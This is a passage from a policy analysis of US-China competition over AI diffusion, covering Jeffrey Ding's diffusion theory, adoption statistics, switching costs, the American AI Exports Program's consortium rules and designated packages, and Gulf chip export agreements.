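Most of the evidence is historical. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews it and includes Ding's reply. During the First Industrial Revolution, British mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and the people they trained brought machinery into many trades. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

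The Soviet Union is a warning that strong research does not guarantee advanced industry. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country. But in 1969 the CIA concluded that average Soviet technology lagged the West's in every major branch of industry, as Ding recounts in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

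Ding (2023) thinks China has a milder form of the same problem. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a Senate committee, he split a well-known index of national innovation into two parts. On measures of invention, China's average world rank was 13.8, close to the American 11.9. On measures of how well new technology spreads, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Ding also counted the universities able to train average AI engineers, which he defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 and the United States 159.

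These figures date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and some are probably out of date. China and Europe had the largest increases in business use of generative AI in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. In an early 2026 interview reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, and on that timescale one good year is weak evidence either way.

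### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that people can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding replies that researchers can make a fair guess by counting how many fields refer to a technology in their patents. Drezner also doubts that politicians will plan for benefits that are decades away. Ding partly concedes this, but says politicians can at least avoid mistakes such as shutting out Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

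David Kang, of the University of Southern California, argues that size matters more. Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, while China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of American output per head to match total American output. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan at its peak reached about 85% of American output per head and 71% of total output, and China's total is now around 65%. Ding's answer is good on productivity, but a large, inefficient economy can still pay for many data centres and warships.

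Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and so might drive its own adoption. If AI agents can do much of the engineering needed to install AI, a shortage of engineers would hold China back less than Ding's cases suggest. This would be the most damaging objection if true, but the historical cases can't show whether it is.

The theory also covers less than its admirers in the AI debate tend to assume. Ding told the senators that his argument had less bearing on military power. The theory also concerns how technology spreads within a country. A Kenyan company that makes good use of a Chinese model raises Kenya's productivity, whoever supplied the model. Krishnan's idea that market share abroad measures victory therefore needs a separate argument that customers who start with one country's AI will find it hard to switch.

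### AI Plus

China's leaders seem to agree with Ding about the value of widespread use. On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the use of new AI devices and agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan's goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

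The State Council did not define what counts as use. A phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a redesigned factory, and local officials with a target to meet have a reason to count generously. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, raised this problem in a review of Ding's work when he asked who decides that a technology has spread successfully, and by what measure.

Panelists transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* described AI as infrastructure, like electricity or water. The government's main tool is coordination. Jernite and colleagues found that Beijing is more active than Washington in directing a larger and more scattered group of companies. Beijing's funding also includes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with robotics among its main targets, according to Chan.

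China has the most to show in factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51.1% a year earlier, while installations fell in the United States and Germany, according to China Innovation Watch, citing Stanford's AI Index. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no modern AI, so the figure is mainly evidence that Chinese factories are good at adopting automation. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoid robots on assembly lines, but many of the humanoids sold so far have gone to laboratories and shows. Luong expects free models to help because they make AI cheaper to install in factories and warehouses, which then produce data from real work.

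China is weaker at applying AI in offices. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that China's low use of cloud computing makes it harder to upgrade many firms at once. A small manufacturer that keeps its records on one old computer cannot easily add an AI agent, even if the model is cheap.

### Systems at work abroad

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, builds models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. AI Singapore got the Qwen weights free from Alibaba and trained them further on regional languages. The resulting model can run on a good laptop and ranked first among open models of its size in AI Singapore's own language tests.

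In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company, Skyvast, would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026, alongside DeepSeek's models. Neither Skyvast nor Huawei published a price. The US government had warned about the legal risks of Huawei's chips a week earlier, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, seized on the announcement. The minister's office withdrew it within about a day, apparently under American pressure, and Malaysian officials called the project a private venture.

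Companies are also deploying physical AI abroad. In November 2025, the Chinese firm WeRide began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi without a safety driver. Customers book the cars through the American company Uber.

Zipline's autonomous delivery drones, which have carried blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016, are probably the best-documented American system in a poor country. Nisingizwe and colleagues found in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022 that the drones delivered at least 79 minutes faster than road transport on average, and that hospitals threw away 67% less expired blood after a year. In November 2025 the State Department promised Zipline up to $150 million to expand in five African countries, whose governments would pay up to $400 million in fees. This public money weakens the claim that America's offer is free of subsidy.

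Rich countries buy American applied AI on a larger scale. In 2023 England's National Health Service gave a group led by the data company Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect hospital records. Some hospitals said their existing tools were better, and critics worried about dependence on one foreign supplier.

Both governments also train future customers. Mbachu describes an American-sponsored centre teaching digital skills in Burkina Faso and a Chinese college teaching industrial automation to students from Indonesia and Laos.

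### Counting users

Microsoft publishes the widest set of estimates by country. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and quarterly successors estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period, based on anonymous data from Microsoft products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Use varies widely even within Southeast Asia, with 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

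Microsoft describes a widening divide between rich and poor countries. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups:

First half of 2025: 13.1 ÷ 22.9 ≈ 57%

Second quarter of 2026: 16.2 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 56%

People in poorer countries were thus a little over half as likely to use AI as people in richer ones, and this barely changed.

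Levels of AI use are less certain than the trend. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put American use at 54.6% of working-age adults, almost twice Microsoft's 28.3% for the same half-year. China Innovation Watch cites both this survey and China's official count of 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. Estimates for Kenya differ even more. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that one report gives 97.5% and another 8.7%. The higher figure covers only adults who are already online, which excludes many Kenyans.

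None of these figures measure whose AI people use. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) does so by counting visits to chatbot websites from 135 countries. It covers seven American sites and thirteen Chinese ones, according to Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026). Visits to the Chinese sites rose 460% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. American sites still received about 93% of the 8.2 billion visits in August 2025, as Wang and Siler-Evans later reported, which leaves roughly 570 million for the Chinese sites. These counts exclude phone apps, API requests and downloaded models, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models more than American ones.

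| What the figure counts | Date | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 20 chatbot sites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | about 93% | about 7% |
| DeepSeek's share in Russia (Microsoft) | Late 2025 | not given | 43% |
| DeepSeek's share in Cuba (Microsoft) | Late 2025 | not given | 49% |
| World cloud infrastructure (CSIS) | undated | over 50%, three firms | not given |

DeepSeek does best where American companies don't offer their services, so its market shares in Russia and Cuba are weak evidence of what people there would choose if they had access to both. The estimates are also uncertain because, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns, data coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Africa is a better test because people in most African countries can use both DeepSeek and American services. Microsoft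 estimated that DeepSeek's use there was two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributed this to its free chatbot and its promotion with Huawei and phone companies.

Chinese models have a much larger share of traffic on OpenRouter, whose customers shop around on price. Even there, Chinese open models reached nearly 30% only in their best weeks of 2025. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, mistook this for a share of worldwide use. Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter traffic has grown since.

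### How one country can look both American and Chinese

Singapore's government runs much of its computing on commercial clouds from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while its national language programme uses Chinese model weights. Nobody publishes a full count of downloads and spending for Singapore, but a hypothetical company there illustrates why the two measures differ.

Suppose the company generates two billion tokens a month. It sends half the work to a closed American model at $10 per million tokens:

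1,000 × $10 = $10,000

It downloads Qwen once for the other half and runs it on a single H100 chip, rented from an American cloud at $2 an hour for the 730 hours in a month. The chip has to produce about 380 tokens a second, which is realistic for a medium-sized model serving many users at once:

730 × $2 = $1,460

All of this company's spending goes to American firms, although Chinese models process half of its tokens and account for all of its downloads. Alibaba earns nothing from it. If the company rented the chip from Alibaba's cloud instead, the Chinese share of its spending would be only about 13%, because the free model is much cheaper to run.

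The United States also fits the pattern. American laboratories earn far more from their models than Chinese ones do, but Chan told Congress that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model. Airbnb has long rented its computing from Amazon.

### What it costs to leave

A ministry that answers citizens' questions with an AI service can change the model by connecting its software to a new one, rewriting the instructions, repeating the tests and redoing any extra training. It keeps its own data and can reuse them. For a simple service this probably takes weeks, and AI Singapore's moves between Llama, Gemma and Qwen show that even a national programme can manage it. Agents are harder to move when they depend on one supplier's memory, tools and connections to other software. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* describes this as a weakness of Chinese suppliers, whose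 models lack the surrounding tools that American companies sell.

Changing cloud providers is a bigger job, though the fee for taking data out is small. At Amazon's standard American prices, transferring a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out costs about $54,000, and the three big American companies now waive such fees for customers who leave completely. The ministry would spend more on rebuilding databases, logins and security systems designed for one provider, and on running two systems during the move. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch each year. A rate that low suggests that leaving is hard, although some customers must stay because they are satisfied.

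Chips matter to the ministry only if it owns them. A thousand chips at $30,000 each cost $30 million, and exporting them may require an American licence. Most AI software also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese engineers said that adapting models to Chinese chips takes extra work, and that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Huawei's newest chips are more compatible with CUDA, according to Chan, so switching to them may become easier. A country that builds on Huawei's chips would face similar work if it later switched back to Nvidia's.

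Early adoption therefore seems likely to bring lasting customers in cloud computing and chips, but much less likely to do so in models, which customers can replace most easily. This favours the United States, which leads in cloud computing and chips, while China leads in model downloads. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that Washington support American open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain. The case for this support is strongest where a free model brings Chinese infrastructure with it, as the Malaysian project would have done. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets.

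The same facts make the American offer the harder one for buyers to leave. Ravneet Kaur, who chairs India's competition commission, listed lock-in, exclusive partnerships and opaque systems among the risks her agency found in a 2025 study of AI markets. She wants customers to be able to take their data elsewhere, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026). Lock-in also does not make a customer an ally. A supplier can raise its prices or threaten to cut off service, but doing so gives every other customer a reason to look for alternatives.

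### Adoption and local needs

On the same panel, held at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru questioned whether adoption should be the goal. She called openness as a driver of adoption "quite a dangerous frame" for poorer countries, because it draws resources away from health and education. People in these countries also put their languages online and test models built elsewhere, and may get little in return. Something similar has happened with the public digital payment system India built, where two apps, one owned by Google and the other by Walmart, now handle about four fifths of the payments.

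In Africa, the needs competing with AI are often more basic. About 600 million people south of the Sahara have no electricity, and a government that pays for AI licences has less to spend on the power lines most of them would need to use AI. Southeast Asian officials have had to weigh data centres against other users of water and power. By late 2024, the Malaysian state of Johor had turned down nearly 30% of data centre applications.

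The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI" (cheap systems for particular tasks in local languages) and spending on electricity, connections and skills. One working example is a speech recognition tool from the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand. The journalist Karen Hao told the New Delhi audience that Te Hiku asked its community whether it wanted the tool, collected recordings in a few days with people's consent, and trained the model using free software from Mozilla.

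Kapoor's warning applies to some projects more than others. Rwanda's spending on blood deliveries is itself health spending, and the government can compare it with the cost of more vans and refrigerators. A national licence for a chatbot is harder to judge, because its supporters can report the number of users without showing that anyone is healthier or better taught.

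## The American AI Exports Program, July 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration's main tool for winning AI customers abroad is the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages covering every layer of the AI stack, and the Commerce Department chooses which packages American officials will promote to foreign buyers. The list of approved packages came nearly sixteen months after the executive order that called for the program. As of early December 2026, no signed sale of an approved package was publicly known.

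### The order and the request for comments

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan. The order required the Commerce Department to invite proposals from "industry-led consortia", groups of companies that agree to sell together. Each consortium had to offer the full AI stack, name its target countries or regions, say who would build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with export controls.

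The order also enlisted three federal financing agencies, under a committee that the Secretary of State chairs. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee commercial bank loans to them. The International Development Finance Corporation can take a share in a project or insure it against political risks such as expropriation, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for a feasibility study. All three agencies predate the order, and an executive order cannot give them new money.

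In October 2025 Commerce published 28 questions for the public in the Federal Register. It asked what difficulties a consortium might have in covering every layer, and whether to encourage "modularity", which would let a buyer choose only some of the parts. It also asked when to admit foreign companies, such as a country's "national champion". After extending the deadline at industry's request, the department received 238 comments.

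### Help announced in New Delhi

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios announced several measures to make American packages easier to buy. A National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' leading technology companies in the packages. A new US Tech Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers with technical skills to help put AI into public services. The Treasury would set up a World Bank fund to help countries overcome obstacles to adopting AI, and US government lenders would finance purchases of the American stack. Kratsios also announced work on common standards for AI agents.

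The Tech Corps may be the most useful of these for a poor country. If Ding is right that a technology's spread depends on having many competent engineers, a clinic that has a good model but nobody to install it will gain little. But volunteers go home after a year or two, so the benefit lasts only if they train their replacements.

The Export-Import Bank launched its own scheme, ExportAI, on 21 May. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described it as a way for the bank to support AI exports that Commerce had approved. Most of this help is loans and guarantees, which spread the cost of an American system over several years and sometimes reduce the interest. The buyer still has to pay for the system, whereas a Chinese open-weight model is free to download.

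### What a package must contain

Commerce accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, published the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can apply without having a buyer. It must offer something in all five layers, but one company may supply several of them.

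| Layer | Examples | Main condition on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | At least 51% US content by value, with exceptions |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No company from a country of concern |
| Models | General or specialised AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No company from a country of concern |
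| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms or schools | No company from a country of concern |

Pillsbury lists six countries of concern: Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Maduro's Venezuela, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Companies controlled by these countries or their citizens are also excluded, wherever they are based, and a consortium may not use them as subcontractors or local installers. A consortium can apparently still include hardware from such companies if it discloses it, which matters because Chinese parts are hard to avoid in a modern server.

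An "anchor member" leads each consortium, submits its proposal and deals with officials. It must be an American company with experience of selling abroad and no foreign parent, so Samsung's American subsidiary could join a consortium but not lead one. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member. Otherwise a consortium could feature a well-known American company in its proposal and leave most of the work to a subcontractor.

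The 51% rule for hardware is less strict than press reports suggested. If a consortium makes reasonable efforts to show that 51% of the value of its hardware layer is American, officials presume that it meets the US content requirement. They can still approve a package below that level or reject one above it.

The rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because TSMC makes most of the best American-designed chips in Taiwan. Suppose a package contains $70 million of AI servers and $30 million of other equipment, and 80% of the other equipment's value is American. The share of the servers' value that must be American is then:

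(51 − 0.8 × 30) ÷ 70 ≈ 39%

To decide whether a server reaches 39%, Commerce counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Much of the price of an Nvidia chip pays for design work and profit, and the definition leaves some doubt about whether these count. Most packages would qualify under a generous reading, but a strict one might exclude many that use the best chips.

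The company that owns a closed model must be at least 51% American. An open-weight model from a friendly country is also acceptable if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. A consortium could therefore offer Kenya an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, but normally not one of Mistral's closed models, and it could not offer Alibaba's Qwen at all.

Commerce excluded open-weight models "developed by" companies from countries of concern, but did not specify whether a company that retrains a model counts as its developer. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion covers models derived from Qwen, such as AI Singapore's. A strict reading would keep much local-language AI out of the packages.

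Commerce made one further exception, for foreign companies it calls "National Champion Enterprises". In exceptional cases, such a company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. Mistral's closed models could therefore be part of an American package for France but not for Morocco. A government can use the exception to include its own industry, provided that the industry already has a company good enough to qualify. A Kenyan firm with a health application does not need the exception, because the ordinary rules allow foreign companies to supply applications.

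### How officials judge a proposal

A proposal that meets these conditions goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether approving it is in the national interest. The departments of State, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Kratsios's office advise on the decision. They consider compliance with the rules, the aims of Trump's order, national security and cybersecurity. The program has no limit on the number of packages, no ranking and no fixed score. The weight of each factor can change with the proposal and the target market.

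CyberScoop judged that this wording gave federal officials wide discretion. Some discretion is reasonable because a data centre in Japan and a farming app in Ghana have little in common. But neither companies nor governments hoping for a package for their country can tell from the rules whether they will succeed. Buyers could look up the limits in Biden's diffusion rule, although it was harsher on most of them.

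According to the Commerce Department's *FAQs*, a proposal might fail if, for example, the consortium cannot confirm that it meets the ownership rules, or a person associated with one of its members is under criminal investigation over export controls. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

### What approval is worth

Commerce calls its approval "designation". A designated package joins a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Its companies may get introductions to foreign governments, support in bidding for particular contracts and a place at official events. The government may also review their export licence applications sooner and refer the companies to federal lenders. Each package receives at least one of these benefits, but only when officials think it serves American interests.

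Designation does not come with an export licence or funding. Export-control officials can still block the chip exports, and a lender that receives a referral still applies its own credit rules. Commerce also declined to promise any particular support for a consortium.

Companies outside the programme can still get help from Commerce, which kept the right to support them when that is in the national interest. It was already helping American companies through its embassy staff and its Advocacy Center, which supports American bidders for foreign contracts. The main benefit of designation is probably faster licensing, which matters most in countries where American chips need a licence.

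### From "AI" to "SI"

The programme changed its name while companies were waiting for decisions. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

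Dickey wrote in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, that existing legal definitions remained unchanged for the time being. The new name also didn't change what the packages had to contain. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. Commerce also uses SI for a tool that labels data or an app that advises farmers, so foreign buyers should read it as a synonym for AI.

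### The 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had planned to take 14 working days to check that each application was complete and another 60 days to decide. On that timetable, a complete application that arrived on the last day would have received a decision by about 19 September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November, roughly two months later.

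Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity products and Snowflake sells data software, so a company did not need its own chips or a frontier model to lead a consortium.

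Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its package. The hardware layer is Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, which runs on American infrastructure. Informatica handles the data, and customers build AI agents on a Salesforce platform that uses both the company's own models and other developers'. A full-stack package can therefore be mainly a software subscription. Commerce had promised to interpret the five layers "expansively", and this package suggests that it did.

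Press reports about "AI national champions" probably refer to this list. On the day Commerce published it, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was about to designate more than two dozen AI firms under the export programme. The Journal expected Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them. There are only 19 consortium leaders, so the Journal was presumably also counting other consortium members. The phrase "national champions" is confusing because the programme's own "National Champion Enterprises" are foreign companies. It also wrongly suggests an exclusive status, since Commerce can add as many packages as it likes.

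### The on-demand route

On 30 November Commerce opened a second route, for "on-demand" consortia. Companies form these in response to a particular foreign opportunity and need to supply only the layers the deal requires. A government that already has a data centre could therefore buy just American cybersecurity, without chips, in a supported deal.

This departs somewhat from Trump's order, which required every proposal to include a full-stack package, but the change is sensible. Few buyers start with nothing, and under the original rule a company that specialized in one layer had to find partners for the other four before it could apply. Large companies that already sell in several layers could do that much more easily than small ones.

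### How a health ministry would buy

Indonesia has more tuberculosis than any country except India. Suppose that its health ministry wants an AI system to read chest X-rays and answer clinic workers' questions in Indonesian. The budget is $40 million, and the ministry would like to run the system in its own data centre in Jakarta so that patients' records stay in the country. The purchase might go as follows:

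1. The ministry asks the American embassy what is available, or contacts the National SI Center, which Commerce is setting up as the main gateway for these exports. Officials show it the packages on offer for Indonesia. Nobody has to approve anything yet.

2. The ministry runs a tender under Indonesian law, and its own government must approve the budget. Designation gives a consortium no legal advantage here. If two designated consortia bid, American diplomats would normally support both equally, so their advocacy helps only against foreign rivals.

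3. The winning consortium chooses a local installer. It has to reject any company under Chinese ownership, even if that company built the ministry's existing network.

4. The consortium applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for permission to send the chips. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips for Indonesia have needed a licence, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The application may move up the queue, but the bureau can refuse it or attach conditions.

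5. Commerce refers the ministry to the Export-Import Bank, which must approve the loan. The bank normally finances up to 85% of a contract, or $34 million here, and the buyer pays the other $6 million in advance. Indonesia's finance ministry would probably have to guarantee repayment.

6. Indonesian regulators approve the X-ray software as a medical device and check how the system handles personal data.

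7. The ministry and the companies sign a contract, to which the US government is not a party. If either the licence or the loan is still pending, a careful lawyer would make the contract depend on it.

In this example, Washington controls the licence and the loan, and Indonesia controls the other approvals. The Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* describes a shorter path from menu to transaction, with officials available to "facilitate deals", but all of these approvals would still be needed.

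The ministry could avoid the chip licence by renting chips instead of buying them. The new rule exempts chips that go to companies with headquarters in the United States, if the exporter reports them. Amazon and Microsoft already have data centres in Indonesia, so the ministry could keep its records in the country on American-owned machines and skip the fourth step. Renting is therefore the quickest option, but cloud services are among the hardest parts of the stack to leave later.

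### Buyers who want to mix suppliers

Many governments would rather choose each part separately, perhaps combining an American cloud with a French model and a local application. The full-stack rule does not directly prevent this, since it applies to what a consortium offers. Commerce allowed individual sales to include only some of the layers, so an Indonesian official could ask for a package's hardware and security but decline its model.

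The consortium may not offer good terms to a buyer who wants to purchase or replace layers separately. Companies that price five layers together can make the parts expensive to buy on their own, and support contracts may cover only the combination that the consortium tested. The programme does not require separate prices or a right to replace one layer later, so a buyer who wants either will have to negotiate for it. Designation does not exempt the companies from American antitrust law, but that law offers limited protection to a foreign buyer such as an Indonesian ministry.

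Chinese models are the clearest case where mixing is difficult. The ministry could download Qwen and run it on its own American servers without breaking the programme's rules. But no designated consortium could include Qwen in its package, so the ministry would have to install and secure the model itself or pay someone outside the programme to do it. A ministry with few engineers would probably accept the American model in the package, even if the Chinese one were cheaper and good enough.

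The on-demand route removes much of the difficulty for buyers who know what they want, because they can request a proposal for, say, only two layers. Inexperienced buyers are the most likely to choose from the standing menu and the least able to judge what they are giving up. Commerce could help them at little expense by publishing the price of each layer and the cost of replacing it.

### Would the companies have made the sales anyway?

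The main criticism of the programme is that it may officially endorse sales that would have happened without it. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the administration should instead run the programme as economic statecraft, using trade and finance for foreign policy ends.

The value of official help depends on how much it changes the chance of a sale:

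value of help = (chance with help − chance without help) × size of the sale

In two hypothetical cases, official support raises the chance of a $500 million cloud contract in Japan from 90% to 92%, and the chance of a $50 million health system in Kenya from 10% to 40%.

Japan: (0.92 − 0.90) × $500 million = $10 million

Kenya: (0.40 − 0.10) × $50 million = $15 million

The help is worth more in Kenya than in Japan, although the Kenyan contract is a tenth of the size. If the aim is to keep countries from depending on Chinese AI, the difference in value is even larger, because Japan was unlikely to choose a Chinese supplier.

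Commerce counts the full value of the contracts it supports, which would favour the Japanese case. In October 2026 its *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited official advocacy with $383 billion of sales since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same part of Biden's term. The total covers every kind of export and includes sales that American companies might have won without help. Officials judged this way have good reason to support the largest deals and the safest customers.

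The programme's rules partly answer the criticism. A proposal must identify foreign competitors in its target market. Its case is stronger if a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and if Washington could influence the choice, but neither condition is required. Because there is no limit on the number of packages, Commerce never has to choose a contested market over an easy one. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some of its future sales would surely have happened without the programme.

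Running the programme as statecraft would mean making harder choices about which deals to support. Commerce could start with the overlooked markets that the Carnegie Endowment named, such as Indonesia and Kenya. It could also require evidence that a rival supplier was competing or that the buyer could not borrow commercially, and reserve loans and diplomats' time for those cases. The on-demand route makes this test easier to apply, because each application concerns a known opportunity and officials can ask who else is bidding. Without the test, the new route could make the problem worse, since companies could wait until a deal was nearly certain before applying for help.

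The government justifies the programme as a way to coordinate American companies and agencies. A foreign ministry may not know which American companies to call, and the companies must deal with several agencies that don't always agree. When the call for proposals opened, William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, described the programme as a "coordinated national effort" to expand exports and support American jobs. He wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to be built on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Chinese suppliers such as Huawei often arrive with state finance already arranged, which puts uncoordinated American firms at a disadvantage.

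This is a good argument for the menu and the introductions. They cost the government little, so a few extra sales would justify them even if most of the 33 packages needed no help. The argument is weaker for faster licensing and finance, where helping one applicant can hurt another. Reviewing some license applications first delays the rest, and lending to a customer who could have borrowed elsewhere uses money that might have gone to Kenya. Faster licensing also solves a problem that Washington created, most recently with the November rule for Indonesia and four other countries.

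The results so far can't settle the argument. In late November the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal with Qatar that will allow tens of billions of dollars of chip exports, but the deal is between governments and is not known to include the sale of a designated package. The lack of sales is not yet a sign of failure, because a public tender takes months and less than three weeks had passed since Commerce named the packages.

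The clearest early sign of success would be a contract with a buyer that had been about to choose a Chinese system. Malaysia looked like such a buyer in May 2025, when a deputy minister briefly announced the Huawei and DeepSeek project. At the time, the US government could warn Malaysia about the project but had no package to offer as an alternative.

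## Who may buy the chips and use the models, May 2025 to December 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day the Commerce Department named 33 American AI packages for promotion abroad, it also announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A week later it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 such chips. After abandoning Biden's diffusion rule, which had published limits for every country, the Trump administration mostly decided access to American AI case by case.

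### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, the same week his officials announced the end of the diffusion rule. The Gulf states had money and cheap energy for data centres, but they needed American permission to buy Nvidia's best chips. The UAE agreed to a framework for AI cooperation and announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would largely run. Nvidia and AMD announced sales to Humain, a state-owned AI company that Saudi Arabia had just set up.

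The licences took another six months. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that the department called rigorous but did not describe. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 on TPP, the government's measure of processing power, and the GB300 scores at least as much:

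35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

That is about 1.6 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country by default over three years, although approved companies could have had more.

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a group of countries that face fewer controls, most of them American allies. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) explains that the UAE government and certain approved companies can now receive AI chips without a licence. The bureau cited the UAE's support for American military operations and its efforts to keep technology from being diverted. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres.

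Under an agreement that runs through 2028, Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 chips, and American-run data centres there may receive up to 200,000. The Commerce Department attached conditions on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks. An American operator can turn away a suspicious customer and risks penalties at home if it doesn't, so this split gives Washington some control after the chips have arrived. The split suits Qatar less well if the aim is AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide for itself how to build and run AI.

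The Gulf deals are hard to reconcile with equal terms for buyers. The UAE could offer investment in American data centres, which Kenya cannot. Singapore buys American fighter jets and hosts US Navy ships, yet it became subject to a licence requirement in November 2026, a few months after the UAE became largely exempt from one. Security concerns may justify the difference, since officials consider Singapore a route for smuggled chips. But the detailed security conditions for the Gulf companies are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the UAE is the safer destination.

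### Reversals on the H20

American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the administration stopped sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July officials told the company they would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The agreement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

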